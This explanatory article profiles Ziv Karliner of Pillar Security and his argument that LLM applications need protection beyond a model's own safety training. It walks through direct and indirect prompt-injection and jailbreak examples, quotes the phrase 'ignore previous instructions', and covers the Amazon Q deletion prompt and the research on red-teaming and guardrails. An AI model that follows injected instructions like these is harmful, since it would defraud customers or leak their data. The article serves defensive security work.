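# Ziv Karliner on securing applications built on large language models

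## Who Ziv Karliner is and the risks he writes about

Ziv Karliner is an Israeli cybersecurity specialist and a co-founder of Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for software built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He writes about LLM applications, which pass users' input and company data to a language model and use what it returns. He argues that a model's safety training does not protect the applications that other companies build on it, and that those companies need their own protection during design, testing and live operation.

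### Career and company

Karliner came to AI from older branches of security. Pillar Security's about page, *Securing Software in the Intelligence Age*, traces his career from Israeli intelligence to IBM Trusteer, which makes fraud-detection software for banks, and Aqua Security, which protects software running in the cloud. He worked on financial cybercrime, cloud security and the software supply chain, which is the outside code and tools programmers use to build a product. He returned to the supply chain in his research on AI coding assistants, including the attack that Pillar named the Rules File Backdoor in March 2025.

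Karliner started building Pillar in late 2023 with Dor Sarig, who had worked with Israel's Ministry of Defense and the security companies Perimeter 81 and Cymulate. Sarig told Refresh Miami, a local technology news site, that a turbulent period in Israel slowed the first months and that hiring began in 2024. The company has offices in Miami and Tel Aviv. In April 2025 it raised $9 million in a round led by the investment firm Shield Capital, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Pillar Security raises $9M to address growing AI-specific security risks* (2025). It has stayed small, with 31 employees in November 2026 according to Startupim (2026), a database of Israeli companies.

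Karliner is probably Pillar's chief technology officer (CTO), but the company's own page gives the founders' titles twice and the two versions disagree. In one, Sarig is chief executive and Karliner is CTO. In the other, Karliner is chief executive and Sarig is chief product officer. The founders may have swapped roles, or someone may have left a stray version on the page, which has no date. Startupim's entry, updated on November 9, 2026, lists Karliner as CTO, and so does his biography for the security conference OWASP Global AppSec EU. Even under the "chief executive" heading, a paragraph on Pillar's page calls him CTO.

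Also on November 9, he and Sarig announced that they were selling the company, in a joint post on Pillar's blog titled *Vanta to Acquire Pillar Security*. Vanta is a San Francisco company whose software helps businesses meet security and compliance standards and prove that they do. Lazarus (2026), in *Vanta hits $300 million ARR as 'shadow AI' explodes across corporate America*, put its annual recurring revenue at $300 million and its value at $4.15 billion. It is unclear whether the sale has closed. The founders' title describes a future purchase, but Fairfield (2026), in *Vanta Wants 'Black Belt Ninjas In Security And GRC'*, wrote a day later that Vanta had announced it "acquired" Pillar. Startupim also lists the deal as done, at a price of $150 million that no second source confirms. News reports often use the past tense for deals that have only been signed, so it is safer to say that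 the sale was announced but its closing has not been publicly confirmed. Vanta's customers write policies for how their staff and software may use AI, and Fairfield reported that Pillar's technology will connect those policies to controls that enforce them.

Karliner has a direct commercial interest in his argument because his company, Pillar Security, sells the controls he recommends. It offers an inventory of a customer's AI systems, simulated attacks on them, governance tools, and guardrails, which are checks outside the model that inspect, and can block, its inputs, its outputs or the software's next action. In July 2026 he and Sarig described these products as a loop, in which the simulated attacks tune the guardrails and records from live use update the inventory. Anyone he persuades that a model's built-in safeguards fall short is a possible buyer. This is a good reason to compare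 his claims with those of people who do not sell guardrails, though it does not show that he is wrong.

Much of what circulates as Pillar's view is also not his. Pillar Security published well over a hundred blog posts between January 2024 and mid-October 2026. Karliner signed eight of them alone and eight jointly, seven of those with Sarig and one with his colleague Eilon Cohen. Three of the solo posts announce products or partnerships. The other five carry most of his argument:

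- an essay on the default protection layers of generative AI systems (October 2024)
- a comment on security tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 (February 2025)
- the report on the Rules File Backdoor (March 2025)
- an analysis of a security incident at Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant (July 2025)
- a post on AI agents that escape their sandboxes, the closed environments built to contain them (July 2026)

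Karliner and Sarig introduced SAIL, Pillar's framework for securing AI systems throughout their life cycle, in July 2025. Guy Balzam and Hadar Yakir signed its 2026 revision. Sarig alone signed *The State of Attacks on GenAI* (October 2024), the analysis behind attack statistics that several security news sites repeated. Sarig also wrote one of Pillar's two posts about the OWASP Top 10, the best-known list of LLM risks, and Yakir wrote the other.

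### One stream of text

To make the risks on that list concrete, suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant that can read order records and issue refunds. The assistant counts as an agent because it can act through a tool, in this case the refund function.

The shop's programmers write the assistant's instructions once: be polite, discuss only the shop's business, refund damaged goods up to $100. Engineers call this text the system prompt. When a customer writes that her lamp arrived broken, the application fetches her order record and the shop's handbook page on breakages, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. It joins the instructions, the record, the handbook page and her message into one long text and sends it to the model, which generates a continuation piece by piece. If the continuation is an ordinary sentence, the application shows it to the customer.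 If it is a refund request in an agreed format, the shop's payment code carries it out.

The weakness comes from joining the builder's instructions and other input into one text. When a conventional program queries a database, the programmer can send the command and the customer's words separately, so nothing the customer types can become a command. A language model has no equivalent barrier. Developers mark where each part of the text begins and train models to give the builder's instructions priority, but that priority is a learned tendency that no mechanism guarantees. Sarig described the consequence broadly in his Refresh Miami interview: "Every input that comes in contact with a model can serve as instructions."

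Prompt injection exploits this. The term covers any text from a user or an outside document that the model follows as if it were the builder's instructions. In the direct form, a customer types that the store manager has lifted the $100 limit for today and asks for $900. In the indirect form, the text arrives with the retrieved material. A dishonest seller on the shop's marketplace might add a note to an order record telling the assistant to send the buyer to a web address to "confirm" her card details. When the buyer asks where her parcel is, the application fetches the record and the assistant passes on the fraudulent link. A filter that examined only her message would find nothing to block.

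Data leakage means that the application reveals information to someone who has no right to it. If the shop lets the model search all orders, a customer who gets the model to look up a neighbor's order can obtain the neighbor's address. Prompt injection can cause a leak, but leaks can also happen without an attacker. For example, the assistant might quote an internal fraud warning in an otherwise helpful reply. The cause is again the single stream, since anything in the text the model receives may appear in its reply. Restricting what the application fetches limits the damage. If ordinary code restricts the search to the logged-in customer's orders, no wording of the request will bring up the neighbor's order.

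A jailbreak is different, although people often use the terms interchangeably. It is input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block, such as a request for help forging bank cards wrapped in a short story. A jailbreak breaks the model maker's rules, whereas the $900 refund breaks only the shop's. Issuing refunds is the assistant's job and a refund doesn't look dangerous in itself, so a model that refuses every request for help with forgery could still pay out the $900.

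### The OWASP list and its editions

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose ranking of web security risks programmers have long used as a checklist. It also has a newer list for software built on language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes this list as the counterpart to the web ranking, with ten risks in order of importance and attack scenarios and remedies for each. The first edition appeared in 2023 and the 2025 edition in November 2024. The current edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, came out on August 3, 2026.

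The 2025 edition ranked prompt injection first and distinguished direct from indirect injection. Data leakage ranked second, under the name "sensitive information disclosure". That entry covered the risk of leaking both training data and information users had given the application, and its remedies ranged from hiding the system prompt to advanced cryptography.

Both risks kept their places in 2026, but many of the lower-ranked risks moved. The table compares the two rankings and gives an example of each risk from the shop's assistant. The newer ranking comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

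| Risk (2026 name) | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | A note in an order record redirects the assistant |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | A customer obtains a neighbor's address |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | The refund tool accepts any order and any amount |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | A downloaded model or add-on contains malicious code |
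| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Someone plants false examples in the training data |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | A script sends endless questions and runs up the bill |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | The assistant invents a right to a refund |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | The assistant recites its refund rules and lists its tools |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | The document search returns files the customer should not see |
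| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | The shop's website runs code that the model wrote into a reply |

The rise of excessive agency reflects the spread of agents. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) divides the risk into too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. For the shop, that could mean an assistant that can delete accounts as well as issue refunds, a refund tool that works on every customer's orders, and large payments that go out without a person's approval. Each of these would increase the damage from a successful prompt injection, though none is itself an attack.

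OWASP also changed how it ranks the risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) credits hundreds of security experts and research on thousands of real incidents. It also links the entries to other reference works, including MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts the number of incidents at 7,714 and notes that OWASP had never before analyzed such a collection, though a community vote is still the main basis for the list. According to the edition itself, "The vote and the data parted ways in specific, useful places," and Invicti's headline adds that the top risk "almost didn't make it". Prompt injection has kept first place throughout, but its position was evidently less certain than that record suggests. Incident counts are also biased, since they miss attacks that nobody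 noticed and leaks that companies kept quiet.

Rich Harang, who helped write an earlier version of the list, criticized the 2025 edition in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025). He called prompt injection "in many ways the fundamental vulnerability of LLM applications" and thought the entry on it largely sound, but complained that the remedies in other entries often did not fit the threats. For example, the edition suggested protecting against data leakage with homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data while it stays encrypted. Harang objected that this protects users from an untrustworthy operator of the model. It does nothing against someone who is allowed to send the model questions and read its answers, as the shop's nosy customer is.

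He was more critical about system prompt leakage. He wrote that builders should treat the system prompt as public, and that the real danger is that they believe it is secret. They should therefore place every security control outside the model. The 2025 edition listed this fourth among its remedies for that risk, and Harang wanted it first. The shop's $100 limit shows why, since a limit written in the instructions holds only as long as the model follows them, while one written into the payment code holds whatever the model outputs.

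The 2026 edition renamed that entry "hidden context exposure" and widened it to include tool descriptions, user roles, permissions and workflow rules. Meiri counts it among the risks that gained prominence, although it slipped from seventh place to eighth. He defends the broader category because attackers gather information before they attack. His team at the internet company Akamai studied more than 170 assistants in real use and found that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive data but still describe its tools and limits, which helps an attacker write a better prompt injection. Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications and plans to add a detector for this kind of probing, so Meiri, like Karliner, has a commercial interest in the subject. His finding is compatible with Harang's advice, because hidden instructions can help an attacker even when nothing important depends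 on their secrecy.

Harang's demand for controls outside the model also resembles Karliner's position, but it could cover two kinds of control. A spending limit in the payment code is a fixed rule that no wording can get around. Guardrails that classify messages as hostile or harmless can make mistakes, and they are a large part of what Pillar sells.

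## Why he says a model's own safety training is not enough

Karliner made his case in two short posts on Pillar's blog. In October 2024, he described the default protections a company gets when it builds on a language model and argued that attackers can get through all of them. In February 2025, he added that how often attackers get through hardly matters, because one success is enough.

### The two default layers

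Karliner (2024), in *Understanding the Default Protection Layers of Generative AI Systems*, sorts built-in safeguards by who adds them. The model's developer adds the model-level protections, and all the ones Karliner lists are part of training. The developer keeps harmful material out of the training data, rewards responses that follow ethical guidelines, and fine-tunes the model to safety standards. Every application built on the model inherits this training, but the training is general.

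Prompt-level protections are rules that the application's builder writes into the system prompt. They can include ethical guidelines, forbidden topics, a persona for the model, and background that helps it interpret requests. The online shop can state its $100 refund limit in the system prompt, though prompt injection may override the limit.

Karliner illustrates each layer with an attack. A user who claims to be writing a historical novel asks for the chemistry of old mining explosives, and the model refuses because of its training. A supposed app developer asks a medical assistant about prescription drugs, and it declines because its instructions rule them out. An assistant with the persona of an ancient historian declines to decode modern encryption. All three attacks fail, so the examples show the layers working. A question-and-answer list below the post cites the health-app pretext as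 a way past prompt-level rules, although the model refuses that request in the post.

As evidence of failure, Karliner cites Pillar's attack report, in which 20% of jailbreak attempts succeeded. He writes that attackers get around the basic protections "sometimes with alarming ease", particularly at the prompt level. His explanation is that models are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, and that the interplay of model, instructions and user input is hard to predict. These are reasons to expect some failures, but they give little indication of how many. He concludes that companies need a further layer around the other two to monitor the application and enforce their own policies.

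His division of the layers suggests a better argument, which he does not spell out. The model's training does not cover the shop's rules and the system prompt cannot enforce them, so neither layer can be relied on to stop the shop's $900 refund.

### What Pillar counted in 2024

The 20% success rate comes from Pillar Security's *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, which Sarig published the same month. Williams (2024), in *Pillar Security reveals critical GenAI vulnerability risks*, described the sample as three months of real-world data from more than 2,000 AI applications. Pillar also found that 90% of successful attacks leaked sensitive data. Security Boulevard's *Attacks on GenAI Models Can Take Seconds, Often Succeed* (2024) added that attacks took 42 seconds on average and the shortest took four. An "attack" here was often a short conversation, since a successful attacker needed about five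 interactions with the application.

Karliner quotes the 20% without saying how Pillar decided that an attempt had succeeded, and people can disagree about that. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anyone working from thousands of usage records needs a rule for such cases. A loose definition of success raises the rate, while counting every casual "ignore previous instructions" as an attack lowers it. The rate also leaves out attacks that nobody recognized.

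It is also unclear which defenses the 20% figure measures. Pillar found that attackers had bypassed "GenAI application guardrails", and Karliner uses this as evidence about the model's own training and instructions. But an application's defenses can also include separate filters, which Pillar sells. If some of the 2,000 applications had such filters, part of the 20% reflects their failure too.

The 90% figure needs a similar qualification. According to Pillar, sensitive information got out mainly through prompt leaking, in which an application reveals its own instructions. Those instructions can contain business secrets or personal data, or just a harmless list of rules. Following Harang's advice to treat the system prompt as public would make many such leaks unimportant.

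Another headline finding, that customer service chatbots were the most targeted applications, reflects their large share of the sample. According to AppSec Adventures' *State of Attacks on GenAI* (2024), they made up 57.6% of the applications and drew 25% of the attacks. The average support chatbot therefore drew only about a quarter as many attacks as the average other application.

Pillar's data shows that people were attacking ordinary business software in 2024 and that some attacks worked quickly. It can't be used to estimate the success rate for companies in general, because the sample was not random. Companies that let a security firm collect their usage data may have better defenses than others, or they may have sought help because they attract more attacks. The models behind that software are also several generations old.

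### DeepSeek R1 and the single success

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. News reports soon said that R1 had failed 100% of jailbreak tests, while research on competing models found failure rates as low as 10% or 26%. In *Rethinking AI Security*, Karliner (2025) objected that "attackers only need one successful exploit". In his view, the gap between 10% and 100% mostly reflects how comprehensive the testers' attacks were rather than how secure a model is. He compared relying on a model's own defenses to relying on staff training alone to stop phishing, or exposing a database to the internet without other security.

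He is right that the choice of attacks can greatly change the result. Plushcap's *GPT-5.2 initial trust and safety assessment* summarizes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, which makes tools for attacking AI systems. The baseline attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time. A stronger method using single messages succeeded 61.0% of the time, and one using a conversation succeeded 78.5% of the time.

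Even a good benchmark's results change when its attacks change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the security company Gray Swan found that prompt injections succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

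Differences between models are still meaningful when testers run the same attacks on all of them. In January 2025, the consultancy WithSecure tested 19 models on 1,912 entries containing common prompt-injection patterns. Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that, with no added protection, the attacks succeeded 77% of the time against DeepSeek's R1 and 27% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. Donato Capitella, one of the researchers, blamed DeepSeek for neglecting safety and security training.

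WithSecure then added protective rules to the instructions, along with markers showing the model which text was data. R1's failure rate fell to 55% and o1-preview's to zero. This is hard to reconcile with Karliner's October post, because these prompt-level protections stopped every attack in the set on o1-preview. They helped R1 far less, so the value of a prompt-level rule depends heavily on how well the developer trained the model to follow it. WithSecure also tested only attack patterns it already knew, and an attacker can invent others.

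Karliner would presumably reply that known patterns are the easy part. He describes an arms race in which attackers move on as soon as a developer blocks a technique. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker conference Def Con, took a similar view that month. *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he called red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, "B.S." because testers will always miss some uses and edge cases. Blocking old techniques still has some value, since the consultancy Kela broke R1 with a 2023 jailbreak that OpenAI had since blocked in its newer models.

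### How far repeated attempts get an attacker

How much one success matters depends on how long an attacker must wait for it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of the results of the others. Then the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | Attempts for at least an even chance |
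|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 95% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 693 |

Karliner's argument holds up well at the rates in the DeepSeek headlines. A model that gives in to 10% of attacks is safer than one that always gives in, but seven attempts give an attacker about an even chance of success, and they take about five minutes at Pillar's average of 42 seconds per attack. The success rate matters a great deal once it is low, however. At 0.1%, the same attacker would need about eight hours for an even chance. The shop would have plenty of time to notice a customer asking for the same $900 refund hundreds of times, and could limit her messages or lock her account.

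This answer to Karliner also partly supports him, because spotting repeated attempts requires monitoring, which is one of his recommendations. The model's developer can do some of this monitoring. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes treating accounts more conservatively when the company considers them higher risk. The one-success argument also applies to guardrails, since a filter that makes mistakes will eventually let an attack through if the attacker can keep trying.

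Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's strongest attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. They are lower probably because the average mixes easy and hard targets. For example, if attacks never worked on half the targets and worked 9.4% of the time on the other half, the average would be 4.7%, but the overall success rate could not exceed 50% however many attempts were made.

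The formula understates the risk from an attacker who learns. The attacker can reword a message after each refusal, so the tenth attempt may be much better than the first. Once the attacker finds wording that works, they can reuse or sell it until someone blocks it, and those later attacks are more likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

Indirect prompt injection also lets an attacker spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's account of its tests before release, gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. At a 0.1% success rate, the attacker would hijack one assistant on average. Each recipient would see a single email, so a check for repeated attempts on one account would find nothing, and only someone comparing many inboxes could spot the pattern.

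### What newer models withstand

The best case against Karliner rests on results from after he wrote the two posts. Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on September 1, 2026. For the card, Gray Swan ran 1,804 prompt-injection attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tried to cause serious harm such as stealing data or moving money. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. A company could cut this risk at least ninefold by switching from another developer's model to Fable 5.1.

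The attacks came from public competitions, and Anthropic reported results only for models that had not been targets in them. It noted that targeted models usually do worse because contestants tailor their attacks, so someone who studied Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often than these results show. Anthropic's general blocking classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests, were also running and sent 23% of the test runs to an older model. This made little difference to the outcome because the older model resisted about as well. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen, but 0.3% of the time in coding.

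Jailbreaks have also become harder. Anthropic had outside testers try to get Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs tested it for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and never got a complete working attack from the model alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked Fable 5.1 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two.

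OpenAI reported a large improvement from training as well. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers and later detection of abuse.

Protective instructions in the prompt also measurably reduce harmful responses. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests in seven languages and measured how often its responses gave no help with the harm. The share was 94.67% without a system prompt and 99.53% with the instructions from Anthropic's own chat product, which reduced failures by a factor of about 11. These were direct requests without jailbreaks, so the result does not show how well the instructions work under attack. A company that builds on the model through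 Anthropic's API starts from the lower figure and has to write its own instructions.

In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at CAISS found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. A company that upgrades its model for better performance could therefore lose some protection without noticing.

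In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote of prompt injection that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025). A year later he acknowledged progress in the title of a post, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, but better resistance is still far from security. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

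Safeguards around the model can greatly reduce successful attacks. In May 2026, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat. Safeguards helped much less in an earlier test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer, lowering the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, VentureBeat reported.

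Training alone has also made a large difference. According to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attack attempt on Opus 4.6 in computer use without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, compared with 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview two months later. Karliner's two layers also leave out the checks that model developers run outside the model, which now do some of what he assigns to a separate security platform. But Anthropic says its prompt-injection detectors run in many of its own products, so a shop that connects the same model to its own refund tool cannot assume it gets them too.

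## Protection from design to live operation

Karliner's remedy for the gaps in built-in safeguards is SAIL, the Secure AI Lifecycle, a catalogue of risks and controls sorted by the stage at which a company should deal with them. *Introducing the SAIL Framework* (Sarig and Karliner, 2025) presented a first version with more than 70 risks in seven phases. A year later, *Introducing SAIL 2.0 Framework* (Balzam and Yakir, 2026) raised the number to 91 and rewrote the phases for agents. Pillar offers the framework for free and reports more than 50,000 downloads. The 2026 post also describes these as 50,000 security teams, but one team can download a document several times, and a download doesn't show that anyone used it.

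### The seven phases

The table gives an example risk and control for each phase from the 2025 post, followed by what the 2026 version added or stressed.

| Phase | Example risk (2025) | Control (2025) | For agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | A team tests a model on customer data and overlooks privacy rules | Policies, threat modeling, a safe place to experiment | Levels of autonomy that determine how strict the controls are |
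| 2. Code/No code | A marketing analyst builds a model on sensitive data without telling the IT department | Automated searches for AI systems, central oversight | Agents' identities and configurations join the inventory |
| 3. Build | Unlabeled personal data in a training set reaches the live product | Data classification, audits of documentation | A map of what each agent can reach, to find routes for an attack |
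| 4. Test | Teams rate flaws differently and neglect serious ones | Shared methods and ratings, trained testers | Attacks through tools, memory and other agents |
| 5. Deploy | Prompt injection | Hardened instructions, input checks | A policy check on every action, and a way to stop an agent midway |
| 6. Operate | An agent writes code that lets an outsider control the machine | A sandbox, code review, records of actions | Limits on files, networks and credentials; isolation between agents |
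| 7. Monitor (2026: Govern) | A model trained on customer reviews loses accuracy as language changes | Performance checks and alerts | Retiring agents: cancel their credentials, wipe their memory |

Several of the 2025 examples involve no attacker, so SAIL covers more than the jailbreaks and prompt injection in Karliner's argument. The 2026 version concentrates on what an agent can do. In Pillar Security's original entry, *Direct Prompt Injection*, the attacker tells the model to output confidential data. In its replacement, *Direct Prompt Injection at Agent Entry*, the attacker tells an agent to use its export tool to send out the customer database.

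Some of the changes are smaller than Pillar's announcement suggests. Balzam and Yakir call retirement new, but Pillar Security's *Build Your AI Security Roadmap With the SAIL Framework*, the page for the first version, already included "structured decommissioning procedures" under monitoring, and the second version adds the steps for them.

Protecting every stage also has support from outside the security industry. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the research institute RAND, divides the work into design, development, deployment and operation, and warns that a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. Some of its advice, such as protecting model weights, is for companies that run their own models. The online shop rents its model, so it can do little to protect the weights.

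### Threat modeling before release

Threat modeling means listing, before release, what an attacker could want, where they could get in and what would stop them. An attacker might want refunds, card details or other customers' addresses from the shop's assistant. They could get in through the chat box or any text the assistant retrieves, so the shop's team has to ask who can write to each source. The team finds that marketplace sellers can add notes to the order records, which makes those records a way in. When the team asks what would stop a $900 refund, it finds that the $100 limit exists only in the system prompt.

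Before any customer uses the assistant, the team can fix both problems by keeping sellers' notes out of the text the model receives and moving the limit into the payment code. Pillar Security's *No Action-Authorization Policy Defined* adds a list of high-risk actions that the company always blocks or sends to a person. The shop might let the assistant refund up to $100, require a person's approval above that, and never let it delete an account.

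A threat model does not block attacks by itself, and it covers only the system it was written for. If the shop later adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, a thief could use it to redirect parcels, a threat that is not on the original list. Pillar Security's *Incomplete Threat Modeling for AI and Agentic Systems* therefore recommends updating the threat model as the system changes. It also suggests having a language model look for threats alongside people.

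### Red-teaming the whole application

Red-teaming checks whether the defenses on that list work. Pillar Security's *Incomplete Red-Team Coverage* warns against testing only the underlying model, and gives the example of an attacker who hijacks an assistant through a flawed plugin that nobody tested. Benchmark results for new models are limited in the same way, because a model that resists 99.9% of prompt injections can still be part of an application whose order search returns everyone's orders.

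The shop's testers could put a harmless instruction in a dummy order record and see whether the assistant follows it. They could log in as one test customer and ask for another's order. They could also request a refund over the limit and then check the payment records, because a refusal in the chat doesn't prove that no refund was issued. If the assistant can pass work to other agents, the testers need to test the agents together. In Pillar Security's *Untested Tool Chain and Multi-Agent Workflows*, every agent passes its own test, but an attacker uses an agent with few permissions to reach one with many.

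These tests can find flaws but can't show that none remain, as Karliner argued about DeepSeek's test results. They also go out of date when the shop changes its model, instructions or tools. Pillar Security's *Untested Agent* calls for documented tests of each major version before approval. This helps only if the shop notices when its supplier updates the model.

Karliner was also one of four presenters from Pillar at "From Prompts to Payloads", a two-hour workshop on such attacks at OWASP's conference in Vienna on June 26, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). It offered short exercises in attacking a deliberately vulnerable web application with a built-in agent. According to the joint abstract, the most dangerous attacks use the model as a route to conventional targets. For example, a prompt injection might lead to an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Karliner's critics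 agree that much of the danger depends on what the model can reach.

### Guardrails in live use

A guardrail on incoming text might flag the customer's claim that the store manager has lifted the refund limit. Pillar Security's *Runtime Guardrails* advertises a product that judges what users and agents intend, as well as matching known patterns. The guardrail must also check retrieved text to catch the dishonest seller's note. Pillar Security's *Indirect / Cross-Source Prompt Injection (XPIA)* recommends treating such text as untrusted, cleaning it and accepting it only from approved sources. Restricting sources would not help the shop much, because the note is in its own order database, which would be approved.

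An output filter can mask a card number because the format is recognizable. A neighbor's address is harder to catch because it looks just like the customer's own, so the filter would have to know whose order it came from. Pillar Security's *Sensitive Data Exfiltration via Agent Output or Tool Calls* notes that data can also leave through an action, as when an agent copies customer records into an email. Checking only the chat reply would miss that. The seller's fraudulent link is easier to catch because the shop can block every web address outside its own site.

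For the $900 refund, the most useful guardrail is a check on the agent's actions. Pillar Security's *Missing Action-Level Authorization at Runtime* describes an agent that is checked once at the start of a session and then uses its tools 200 times, including for sensitive actions, without another check. The remedy is to check each action and send sensitive ones for further approval. Balzam and Yakir point out that permitted actions can also combine to cause harm, and they too recommend authorizing every action. But if each action is checked separately, ten refunds of $90 would all pass a $100 limit and cost the shop $900, so the shop also needs a limit on the total.

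### The Amazon Q incident

In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official update of Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. The code contained a prompt for the AI assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. In *Analyzing the Amazon Q Incident Using the SAIL Framework*, Karliner (2025) used the case to show how SAIL works. He wrote that the attacker's pull request, a proposed change to the code, had been approved.

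Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explained the breach differently. According to its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held an access token, a digital key to the code repository, with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add the code, and an automatic process included it in version 1.84.0. AWS did not mention anyone approving a pull request. Its account points to the token's broad permissions rather than the careless reviewer in Karliner's, though the two accounts may describe different steps of one attack.

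The malicious code reached users but did no damage. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* records that the code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, but a syntax error made the call fail. AWS replaced the key and released a clean version. Karliner's post, published four days after AWS last updated its bulletin, mentions the extension's 950,000 installations and the harm the attack could have done, but not the syntax error that prevented it.

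He listed risks and controls for all seven phases, but he worded most of the risks as things that "may" happen to any company and did not show that Amazon had failed at each phase. His controls for the build phase fit Amazon's account best. Granting only necessary permissions and auditing them regularly could have exposed the overpowered token before anyone misused it. A security review of outside contributions would have worked only if it covered every change going into a release, because the attacker had the token. An alert about the unexpected change might also have worked if someone had acted on it before the update went out.

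If the attacker's code had worked, controls on users' machines, such as human approval for destructive commands or a sandbox with its own limited credentials, might have saved the files. A prompt filter would have been weaker protection because the code was already running inside the extension, and code there can often delete files without calling a language model.

Karliner concluded that AI systems need specialized controls beyond ordinary application security. Although the malicious prompt was a new kind of payload, the attacker got in through an old problem with a conventional remedy, so the incident is better evidence for his advice on permissions and the software supply chain than for AI guardrails.

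### Filters or limits on access

Critics of guardrails accept that the model's own defenses are insufficient, but they doubt that a second model reading the same text can make up for the shortcomings. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) attributes prompt injection to the mixing of instructions and data, a weakness that a guardrail built on a language model can share. A chapter on AI security published by Manning calls guardrails "filters, not hard boundaries" and recommends combining them with monitoring and containment.

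The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including several filter models. They broke most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although attackers' success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations. The researchers had more skill and computing power than most people who would try to cheat a shop, so 90% is a poor estimate of everyday risk. But their result shows that a filter's score against a fixed set of attacks can be nearly worthless for predicting how it will perform against someone who studies it. The same caution applies to Anthropic's results for the safeguards on its browser agent.

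Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. It warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and advised builders to limit the harm a manipulated model can do. Aleyner and Familusi (2026), in *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption*, describe a support agent that opens a customer's attachment and finds a hidden instruction to send the customer database to an outside address. If the agent can neither search the whole database nor contact outside addresses, it can't send the database even if it tries to follow the instruction. Their employer, Docker, sells software for isolating programs, so this side of the argument has a commercial interest too.

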